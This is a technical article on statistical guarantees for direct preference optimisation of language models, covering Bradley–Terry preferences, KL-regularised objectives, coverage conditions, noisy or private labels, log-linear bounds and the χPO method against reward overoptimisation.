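# Statistical guarantees for direct preference optimisation: finite data, misspecified models, noisy labels and differential privacy

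## What direct preference optimisation does and what a finite-sample guarantee says

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. In DPO, they minimise a loss function computed from the comparisons and the language model's own probabilities, as in supervised training, so they need no separate scoring model.

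The method is widely used. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have applied it to production-scale models and that OpenAI offers it in its fine-tuning interface for the GPT-4.1 series. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage that reuses the Olmo 3 preference data.

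Any real set of comparisons is finite and noisy, so the trained model differs from the one that unlimited clean data would produce. A finite-sample guarantee is a theorem that bounds, with high probability, how far the trained model's expected reward falls below that of some benchmark model. The bound depends on the number of comparisons.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Theorists call a language model a policy, meaning a rule π that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. In the textbook procedure, developers sample two responses to a prompt from π_ref and ask a person which one they prefer. They store the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, and repeat this n times.

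Most of the theorems assume that both responses come from π_ref and that a noisy human choice determines which one is preferred, so they do not strictly apply to some of the data used in practice. Rafailov and colleagues already expected developers to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from some other model. The Olmo 3 team pairs each response with a deliberately worse one. In Instella-MoE's data, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.

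The standard assumption about the human choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden numerical reward r*(x, y), and the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^\star(x,y_1) - r^\star(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a reward difference of 0, each response wins 50% of the time. The better response wins 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

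Annotators can thus disagree even in the ideal case. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% from two RLHF projects in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If every pair were equally hard, 68% agreement would correspond to a preference probability of 0.8, because two independent annotators would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A preference probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4.

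### From the objective to the loss

RLHF and DPO share one objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^\star(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions, with the average taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

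The KL divergence is zero when π and π_ref agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref never would. The temperature β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response and loses the original model's variety.

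The derivation of DPO takes four steps. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation.

First comes the optimal policy. Let Z be the sum over all responses of π_ref(y)·exp(r*(y)/β), and define

$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^\star(y)/\beta}.$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^\star(y)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^\star).$$

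The first term does not depend on π, and the second is optimal when π = π*, so π* is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

The second step solves for the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

$$r^\star(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The log-ratio term is the implicit reward, which can be computed from two sets of probabilities. The Z term is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a language model.

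Third, the Z term cancels. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same β log Z. The preference probability can then be written entirely in terms of policies.

In the last step, a trainable policy π_θ takes the place of the unknown π*, and the developer picks the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most likely. Write r̂_θ(y) = β[log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y)] for the implicit reward of π_θ. The loss is the average, over the stored comparisons, of

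$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression with implicit rewards as the scores. Its gradient raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. When the temperature β is small, even a modest reward difference requires a large change from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 requires the odds between two responses to change by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, from their value under the reference policy.

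Two-stage RLHF first fits an explicit reward model to the same comparisons, using the same logistic likelihood. It then samples responses from the policy being trained, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to raise J_β. With unrestricted policies and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO produce the same π*. This equivalence no longer holds if either condition fails. RLHF restricts the rewards it can fit, whereas DPO restricts the policies and so, indirectly, the rewards.

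RLHF and DPO also differ in sampling. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, but DPO never generates any. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that a DPO policy can have infinite KL divergence from the reference when the data cover only part of the response space, whereas RLHF controls the divergence directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, prefers reinforcement learning to DPO for a related reason: the reward then acts on the policy's own outputs rather than on a fixed dataset.

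### Measuring the shortfall

Write J(π) for expected reward alone, without the penalty. The suboptimality gap of a learned policy π̂ against a comparison policy π_c is J(π_c) − J(π̂). The regularised gap uses the penalised objective instead, with the optimum π* as the comparison: J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂). The first step of the derivation already contains a formula for it. Since J_β(π*) = β log Z,

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^\star).$$

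This identity holds exactly for any policy π. Korbak and colleagues used it to recast KL-penalised reinforcement learning as approximate Bayesian inference, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof.

Suppose there are two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and β = 0.5. Then π* chooses A with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.881. For a policy π that chooses A with probability 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.5 × [0.6 ln(0.6/0.881) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.119)] ≈ 0.127. The left-hand side is also about 0.127, since J_β(π*) ≈ 0.717 and J_β(π) = 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.020 ≈ 0.590. The table repeats the calculation for other policies. Its last column gives the unregularised gap against the policy that always chooses A.

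| Probability of A | KL from reference | $J_\beta(\pi)$ | $J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\pi)$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^\star)$ | Unregularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (reference) | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.500 |
| 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.590 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.400 |
| 0.881 (π*) | 0.328 | 0.717 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.119 |
| 0.950 | 0.495 | 0.703 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.050 |
| 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.000 |

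The two gaps rank policies differently. In the example, going from 0.881 to 1 raises the reward but worsens the regularised objective. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, therefore treat the two gaps separately. RLHF and DPO both target the regularised objective, so a bound on the unregularised gap must include an extra term for the shortfall in reward under π*, which is 0.119 in the example.

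The choice also affects how much data a theorem requires, so two papers that both claim a gap of 0.01 may have proved quite different results. Earlier analyses needed a number of samples of order 1/g² to reach a gap of g. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proved that order 1/(βg) is enough for the regularised gap when g is small, for an algorithm that also gathers fresh feedback during training from a reference policy with good coverage. The identity makes this plausible because the KL divergence grows with the square of the deviation near π*, so small errors add very little to the regularised gap. Expected reward does not have this quadratic behaviour. With β = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the two rates give roughly 1,000 and 10,000 samples, ignoring constants and the size of the model class.

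### How to read a bound

A typical guarantee has the following shape: with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \text{coverage factor} \times \sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here Π is the policy class, the set of policies that training could return. For a sense of scale, *GAW-PO* (2026) fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs with β = 0.1.

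The bound is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Requiring higher confidence loosens the bound only slightly when log|Π| is large, because lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 6.9.

The bound depends on the class size because a bad policy may fit the recorded choices well by chance, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them does. The proof has to rule this out for all of them at once, and adding up the |Π| small probabilities of failure produces the logarithm. If log|Π| is 1,000, roughly the value for a log-linear policy with a thousand features, then n = 209,000 and δ = 0.05 make the square root 0.069. A neural network with seven billion 16-bit weights can represent a finite number of distinct models, and the logarithm of that number is about 78 billion. With the same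 n and δ, the square root is then about 600, which makes the bound uninformative on a reward scale from 0 to 1. A sharper measure of class size would help, but these theorems should not be treated as guarantees for a deployed model. They are useful for showing which quantities drive the error and whether it goes to zero at all.

The constants also matter. The main theorem of *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) concerns a modified DPO called χPO. In its bound, the square root is multiplied by V_max·exp(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward and V_max limits the spread of implicit rewards within the class. The exponential is about 7 for R_max = 1 and about 400 for R_max = 3. Huang and colleagues regard it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, whose logistic curve flattens at large reward differences. Differences of 3 and 4 give win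 rates of 95% and 98%, which take many comparisons to tell apart.

The formula rests on assumptions that it does not state. One is realisability, which means that the class Π contains the target, π* for DPO. Another is that training finds the minimum of the loss. No sample-size bound covers the case where training converges but the model gets worse. This happened in the Instella-MoE team's first DPO run, which converged but left the model less accurate on benchmarks than before. The same recipe had not caused this problem on a dense model, and the team responded by switching off two mechanisms that balance load between the model's sub-networks.

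The coverage factor is where the theorems differ most. Huang and colleagues measure how well data from π_ref cover a policy π by

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is 1 for the reference policy itself and grows as π favours responses that the reference rarely produces. A guarantee has single-policy concentrability if its coverage factor depends only on C^π for the comparison policy. It rests on all-policy concentrability if the factor depends on the largest C^π over the whole class.

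Suppose that the reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.2 and a bizarre one with probability one in a million. The policy that always gives the good answer has C^π = 5. If the class also contains the policy that always gives the bizarre answer, the all-policy figure is a million. In bounds of this type, the required number of comparisons is proportional to the coefficient, so using the all-policy figure multiplies it by 200,000. The larger figure reflects a real danger, because in 209,000 pairs the bizarre answer will probably not appear, or will appear once and perhaps win by chance, and a learner that ignores the uncertainty in its estimates may move towards it. The usual way to remove the dependence on the worst policy is pessimism, which penalises responses whose reward the data leave uncertain.

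Plain DPO has no such protection. Song and colleagues measured coverage more strictly still, by the largest single ratio π/π_ref over all policies, prompts and responses, and proved that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimum only with this global coverage. For RLHF, covering the policies within a limited KL distance of the reference is enough.

Even the single-policy coefficient can be very large for long responses. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response probability one half, a policy that always returns that response has a coefficient of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Such guarantees are therefore useful only when the comparison policy stays fairly close to the reference policy.

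### Four departures from the ideal

The ideal case assumes that the policy class is large enough, that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that those choices are recorded accurately, and that users want what the annotators wanted. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

The policy class may be too small to contain π*. Rafailov and colleagues found π* by optimising over every possible conditional distribution, and a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent them all. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can go wrong in this case even with unlimited clean data.

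The preference model may be wrong. Bradley–Terry preferences are transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Real judgements can be circular, with C usually beating A. In that case no reward function generates them, and the suboptimality gap is undefined. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles this case by seeking the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival.

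When labels are corrupted, people's preferences still follow the Bradley–Terry model, but slips, careless annotators or deliberate poisoning cause the dataset to record some of them wrongly. The mildest version of this problem flips each label at random at a known rate. Zhou and colleagues use a harsher version from Huber's work in robust statistics, in which each label has probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution.

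Finally, the preferences in deployment may differ from those in the training data. The model can then serve its users badly even if everything in the dataset is correct, and more comparisons from the original annotators will not help.

The comparisons alone often cannot separate these cases. Suppose that 60% of annotators choose response A over B. This is consistent with a reward difference of 0.41 and no labels flipped, a difference of 0.69 and a fifth of the labels flipped at random, or a population in which three in five people always want A and the rest never do. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption, and the theorems for the different cases rest on different assumptions.

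### Privacy

A preference can be sensitive in its own right. Jiang and colleagues give the example of politically charged prompts, where the choice between two answers may expose the annotator's views. Differential privacy limits what an outsider can learn from the trained model about any one record. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

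$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. Changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and by at most 2.72 at ε = 1, apart from the small allowance δ. This δ is not the failure probability in the bounds above, although the literature uses the same letter for both. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

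In central privacy, annotators trust the trainer with their raw data, and the trainer adds randomness during training so that the output is safe to release. Local privacy adds the randomness before the data leave the annotator, so annotators don't have to trust anyone else with the raw data.

Privacy definitions also differ in what they protect. The central definition in Zhou and colleagues covers the whole record (prompt, responses and label). Label privacy covers only the annotator's choice and assumes that an attacker already knows the text. That assumption is often reasonable. In the summarisation dataset that Jiang and colleagues cite, for example, the prompts are public Reddit posts and a model wrote the summaries, so the annotator's choice is the only personal part.

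For a binary label, the classic local method is randomised response. The annotator, or software acting for the annotator, reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise. The reported label is therefore wrong 37.8% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 26.9% of the time at ε = 1. An observer who starts with no idea which response the annotator preferred can become at most 62% sure at ε = 0.5 and 73% sure at ε = 1.

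Randomising the labels makes preferences harder to learn because it divides the lean away from an even split by the privacy factor c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). A pair with a true split of 73 to 27 splits about 56 to 44 after randomisation at ε = 0.5, and 61 to 39 at ε = 1. Any computation on an already private label keeps the same ε, so a developer can train on it for as many epochs as needed. If the software drew fresh noise for the same label in every epoch, the ε values would add up, and three rounds at 0.5 would amount to 1.5.

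## Log-linear policies: how the error shrinks with the sample size

With log-linear policies, DPO becomes a logistic regression with a fixed number of coefficients, so its error can be worked out more exactly than for a general policy class. Nika and colleagues used this in an early direct comparison of DPO and RLHF. In their bounds, the statistical part of the error is proportional to 1/n for DPO and 1/√n for RLHF, where n is the sample size. Most of that difference comes from how they prove the two bounds. They also claim that DPO does better than RLHF when the true reward lies outside the assumed class, but this holds only under restrictive conditions.

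### The setting and the theorem

Prompts and responses come from finite sets, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The true reward is linear in d_R known features, r*(x, y) = ω*ᵀφ(x, y). A log-linear policy scores each response with d_P features ψ(x, y) and normalises:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y'))},\qquad \lVert\theta\rVert\le B.$$

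A log-linear policy is roughly like a network whose internal representation of each response is frozen, so that training adjusts only one linear layer on top. Every feature vector has length at most 1, and both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly.

The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the normalising sum cancels. If the reference policy is log-linear with coefficients θ_ref, the DPO score for comparison i is

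$$\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top\bar\psi_i,\qquad \bar\psi_i=\psi(x_i,y_i^w)-\psi(x_i,y_i^l).$$

For log-linear policies, DPO reduces to logistic regression on feature differences. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses this reduction. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), it makes the DPO loss strongly convex, whereas the loss is generally non-convex for other policy classes.

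How precisely the comparisons determine θ depends on the covariance matrix of the feature differences:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bar\psi_i\bar\psi_i^\top,\qquad \Lambda_P=\big\lVert(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\big\rVert=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma)+\lambda}.$$

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps Λ_P finite. If paired responses hardly ever differ along some direction in feature space, λ_min is small and Λ_P is large. (The definition in the paper has the power −1/2, but the proof uses the full inverse, as here.)

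Write π_opt for the policy with the highest expected reward and π̂ for the policy that DPO returns. Theorem 4.2 of Nika and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{opt}})-J(\hat\pi)=D(\hat\pi)+\Theta\left(\Lambda_P\left[\frac{d_P+1}{\beta n}+\beta\lambda B^2\right]\right).$$

Θ denotes an upper bound and a lower bound of the same order; the proof establishes the lower bound on a constructed example. The Θ term bounds the regularised gap. D(π̂) is the difference between the unregularised and regularised gaps, and is at most β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref). The extra 1 in d_P + 1 comes from a dummy feature that carries the reference policy's log-ratio. If λ is about 1/n and β is fixed, the second term inside Θ is at most of the same order as the first.

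The theorem requires the true reward to be linear, the reference policy to be log-linear, and every reward feature to be a linear combination of the policy features. It also requires a sample size at least of order tr(Σ̂†)/(βB²), where tr(Σ̂†) is the sum of the inverses of the non-zero eigenvalues of Σ̂. The first three conditions make the regularised optimum π* log-linear, with coefficients θ* = θ_ref + u/β for some vector u whose product with ψ gives the reward.

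In this formula, the coefficients of π* grow as β falls. To represent a reward difference of 1, they must be at least 5 units from θ_ref at β = 0.1 and at least 50 units at β = 0.01. A class with a fixed radius B therefore does not contain π* once β is small enough.

The loss must also use the correct reference policy. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO has a constant suboptimality gap, however large the sample, when the specified reference policy differs from the correct one by a constant amount.

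### From parameter error to reward gap

The proof starts from the identity that the regularised gap equals β·KL(π̂‖π*). For two log-linear policies, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat\theta}\Vert\pi_{\theta^\star})=(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat\theta}}[\psi]+A(\theta^\star)-A(\hat\theta),\qquad A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\log\sum_y e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}.$$

A is called the log-sum-exp function. Its gradient at θ̂ is the average feature vector under the learned policy. In an expansion of A(θ*) around θ̂, the first-order term therefore cancels the first term of the divergence exactly, and only a squared error remains. The second derivative of A is the covariance of the features under the policy. Since the features have length at most 1, that covariance is bounded, which is what smoothness means here. Hence

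$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\beta\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2.$$

The data do not control this squared length directly. They control vᵀΣ̂v, where v = θ̂ − θ*, and this quantity gives little weight to directions in which paired responses rarely differ. Multiplying by Λ_P covers the worst direction:

$$\lVert v\rVert^2\le\Lambda_P\big(v^\top\hat\Sigma v+4\lambda B^2\big).$$

Logistic regression estimates the product βθ with a squared error of order d_P/n. The squared error in θ is therefore of order d_P/(β²n), and multiplying by βΛ_P gives Λ_P d_P/(βn). The paper's estimation lemma instead bounds the squared error in θ by d_P/(βn). As written, that bound would remove β from the final rate, so the theorem needs the version with β² in the denominator.

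The proof of the lower bound uses features for which A has curvature of at least κ > 0 in every direction. When β is small, π* is nearly deterministic, so its feature covariance and κ are both close to zero. The constant in the lower bound therefore depends on β.

### Why the RLHF rate looks slower

For RLHF, Nika and colleagues bound the regularised gap by the reward model's error, averaged over the difference between π* and the learned policy. This bound is linear in the error. Since the squared error of the reward coefficients is of order d_R/n, their Theorem 4.1 contains a square root:

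$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{opt}})-J(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=D(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})+\Theta\left(\frac{\Lambda_R}{S_R}\sqrt{\frac{d_R+\log(6/\delta)}{n}+\lambda S_R^2F^2}\right).$$

Here F bounds the length of the reward coefficient vector, Λ_R is a coverage factor for the reward features, and S_R = 1/(2 + e^{2F} + e^{−2F}) is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of 2F. With F = 1, dividing by S_R multiplies the statistical error by about 9.5.

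The squared-error argument works equally well for RLHF. Suppose that the reward and policy features are the same and the limits on the coefficients match. Both methods then fit the same logistic regression. The optimal policy for the fitted reward is log-linear, so exact optimisation gives the same policy either way. The two rates are therefore two valid bounds on the same regularised gap. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves both at once for a pessimistic variant of DPO:

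$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\min\left\{\sqrt{C^\star\,\mathrm{Err}^2},\ \frac{C^\star_\infty\,\mathrm{Err}^2}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Err² is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences, and the two C* terms measure how well the data cover π*. If Err² is about d/n and both C* terms are close to 1, the second expression is smaller when β exceeds about √(d/n).

DPO has no faster rate for expected reward either. The lower bound that Nika and colleagues cite for RLHF, from earlier work by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, applies to every method that learns a policy from the same data. In the DPO theorem, the slower rate comes from D(π̂).

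### Choosing the temperature

Let K stand for KL(π_opt‖π_ref). Ignoring coverage and constants, DPO's unregularised gap is at most about

$$\beta K+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Raising β increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at β = √(d_P/(nK)), which gives a total of 2√(d_P K/n). Nika and colleagues leave out K and recommend β of order √(d_P/n), which makes the statistical term the same order.

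With d_P = 1,000 and n = 100,000, their rule gives β = 0.1 and a statistical term of 0.1. For the table, suppose that the reference policy gives the best answer with probability 0.2, so K = ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

| β | Statistical term, d_P/(βn) | Cost of the penalty, βK | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.016 | 1.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.280 |
| 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.254 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.161 | 0.261 |
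| 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0.825 |

The sum changes little between 0.05 and 0.1, so the exact choice matters less than the order of magnitude. The sum depends strongly on K. For the 100-token response in the earlier coverage example, K is about 69 and the smallest possible sum is about 1.7, which guarantees nothing on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

At the balanced β, the remaining difference between the two methods is the number of features. With 1,000 reward features, the RLHF term is also 0.1, and with 100 it is 0.03. The theorem requires the policy features to reproduce every reward feature, so once redundant features are removed, d_P is at least d_R and this comparison can only favour RLHF. The paper extends the bounds to sequential decisions with deterministic transitions and finds the same dependence on dimension. It predicts a larger advantage for RLHF there because a simple reward can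 still require a complicated policy.

They also conclude that RLHF has the smaller gap when n < d, which they describe as the usual case for large language models. However, if d_R = d_P = d, then √(d/n) is above 1 whenever n < d, so neither bound is informative.

The statistical term in the DPO bound grows without limit as β approaches 0, and Nika and colleagues infer that DPO cannot use a very small β. The combined bound above shows that this growth comes from relying on the squared-error argument alone. If the class can still represent π*, lowering β makes DPO choose the response with the highest estimated reward, and the square-root bound still limits the loss. Consistent with this, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* gives DPO a bias proportional to β and a statistical term √(v/n), where v measures the complexity of the policy class, and treats the bias as removable with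 a small enough β.

A small β is a problem for real networks, which are not log-linear. Gopalan and colleagues show that the implicit reward of a smooth policy is approximately linear in its parameters when β is large, with an error of order 1/β. Under the rule β ≈ √(d_P/n), β shrinks towards 0 as data accumulate, which moves it away from the range where a log-linear model is a good approximation.

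### Approximate optimisation

Nika and colleagues also bound the error left after t steps of gradient-based training. In their summary table, this adds the following terms to the two bounds:

$$\text{RLHF: } O\left(\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t+\frac{e^{-t}}{\beta}\right),\qquad \text{DPO: } O\left(\frac1\beta\left(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\right)^t\right).$$

Both expressions shrink geometrically, so after enough steps only the statistical error remains. But the guaranteed rate is very slow. With n = 100,000 and β = 0.1, reducing the DPO term from 10 to 0.1 takes about 4.6 million steps, each using the whole dataset.

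The dependence on β in the DPO term is doubtful. The theorem uses a learning rate proportional to 1/β², which makes gradient descent on θ equivalent to gradient descent on βθ at a fixed learning rate. β should therefore not affect the convergence speed if the range of βθ is held fixed. The proof also bounds the squared gradient below by a positive constant everywhere, but the gradient is zero at a minimum inside the allowed set. Geometric convergence still follows when the data cover every feature direction, because the loss is then strongly convex, and standard results give a speed that depends on the ratio of its smallest to its largest curvature.

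For RLHF, the summary leaves out a constant C that multiplies t in the exponent. The appendix gives its value as

$$C=\frac1Y\exp\left(-\frac1\beta-4\left(B+\frac1\beta\right)\sqrt Y\right),$$

where Y is the number of possible responses. With Y = 2, B = 1 and β = 0.1, C is about 2 × 10⁻³². The result also needs at least nY policy features, which is 200,000 for 100,000 prompts with two possible responses each. These bounds are too loose to favour either method in practice.

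### When the true reward is outside the class

In the last part of the comparison, the true reward is no longer linear. Its best linear approximation is wrong by at most ε_app for every prompt and response. Nika and colleagues find that this adds 2ε_app to the RLHF bound, however much data there is. For DPO, they add

$$\min\big\{2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}},\ O\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^\star}\Vert\pi^\star)\big)\big\},$$

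where π_θ* is now the best log-linear approximation to π*. They conclude that DPO's gap still vanishes with more data if β is of order 1/√n, assuming that the divergence stays bounded.

That assumption is strong because π* depends on β. As β falls, π* concentrates on the best response. Its divergence from any policy that still gives worse responses some probability then grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, so β times the divergence stays roughly constant.

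A small example, which is not in the paper, makes this explicit. Take one prompt and two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, with a uniform reference policy. Suppose that the policy features are identical for both responses, so that the class contains only the uniform policy. Then π* chooses the better response with probability σ(Δ/β), and

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{unif}}\Vert\pi^\star)=\beta\log\cosh\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\beta}\right)\longrightarrow\frac{\Delta}{2}\quad\text{as }\beta\to0.$$

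With Δ = 1 and β = 1/√n, the extra term rises as the sample grows:

| n | β | KL(π_unif‖π*) | β·KL(π_unif‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.431 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 49.3 | 0.493 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 499.3 | 0.499 |

The limit is the reward lost by choosing the worse response half the time. If the reward features are also identical for both responses, the best linear approximation is a constant halfway between the two rewards. RLHF then also returns the uniform policy and loses the same amount as DPO.

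Less extreme classes have the same problem. When the coefficient vector has length at most B and the feature vectors have length at most 1, the worse of two responses has probability at least 1/(1 + e^{2B}). With B = 1, that is 0.119, so every policy in the class loses at least 0.119Δ in expected reward at any temperature.

Two conditions would make the claim hold. The first is that π* is log-linear, which the paper assumes at the start of its section on non-realisable rewards. The extra term is then exactly zero. But the true reward must then be linear in the policy features, up to a constant for each prompt and the known reference log-ratio, so only RLHF's reward class is too small. Giving RLHF the same features would remove the disadvantage. The appendix drops the assumption that π* is log-linear and works with the best log-linear approximation instead.

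Second, the class may be misspecified but become rich enough, as β falls, for β·KL(π_θ*‖π*) to approach 0. This normally requires B to grow, and the appendix bound multiplies the divergence by Y·exp(2B), so the divergence would have to shrink fast enough to offset that factor's exponential growth. The proof also assumes that DPO converges to the best approximation π_θ*, which Gopalan and colleagues show can fail under misspecification. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a later finite-sample analysis, keeps the policy approximation error separate from a statistical term of order d/n.

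### The coverage term

The examples above all set Λ_P to 1, which is impossible for a class with 1,000 features. Each feature difference has length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of Σ̂ add up to at most 4 and the smallest is at most 4/d_P. With a negligible λ, Λ_P is at least 250. The theorem's statistical term at β = 0.1 becomes at least 25, again ignoring the other constants.

Part of this factor comes from the proof, which applies the worst direction's error to the whole parameter vector. If both responses come from the reference policy and π* stays close to it, the features that matter for the divergence vary in the same directions as the features in the data. A leading-order calculation with nearly even preferences then gives a regularised gap of d_P/(βn), with no extra coverage factor. The figure of 0.1 is therefore for a favourable case.

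Poor coverage is an obstacle when the learned policy moves away from the reference. More comparisons from the same source reduce the error in a poorly covered direction only slowly, because the eigenvalue for that direction stays small. Nika and colleagues say they do not aim to mitigate poor coverage. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* says that standard DPO depends on all-policy concentrability because it has no measure of uncertainty. χPO changes the DPO loss so that the data only need to cover one good policy.

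## χPO: a guarantee when the data cover one good policy

Overoptimisation occurs when training raises a policy's estimated reward while the true quality of its responses falls. The reward estimate is least reliable for responses that rarely appear in the data, and training pushes the policy towards those that the estimate overrates. The KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. χPO adds a stronger penalty based on the χ² divergence, and Huang and colleagues prove that its error then depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy alone.

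### How a rare response takes over

Suppose that the reference policy gives a sensible answer to a prompt 99.9% of the time and a bizarre one 0.1% of the time, with true rewards of 1 and 0 respectively. In 1,000 comparisons, the bizarre answer is paired with the sensible one about twice, and it wins each time with probability 0.27. In roughly one dataset in ten, it appears at least once and wins every time. The best-fitting reward then places it as far above the sensible answer as the model class allows. If the class limits rewards to the range from 0 to 1, the bizarre answer gets an estimated reward of 1 and the sensible answer gets 0, the reverse of their true rewards.

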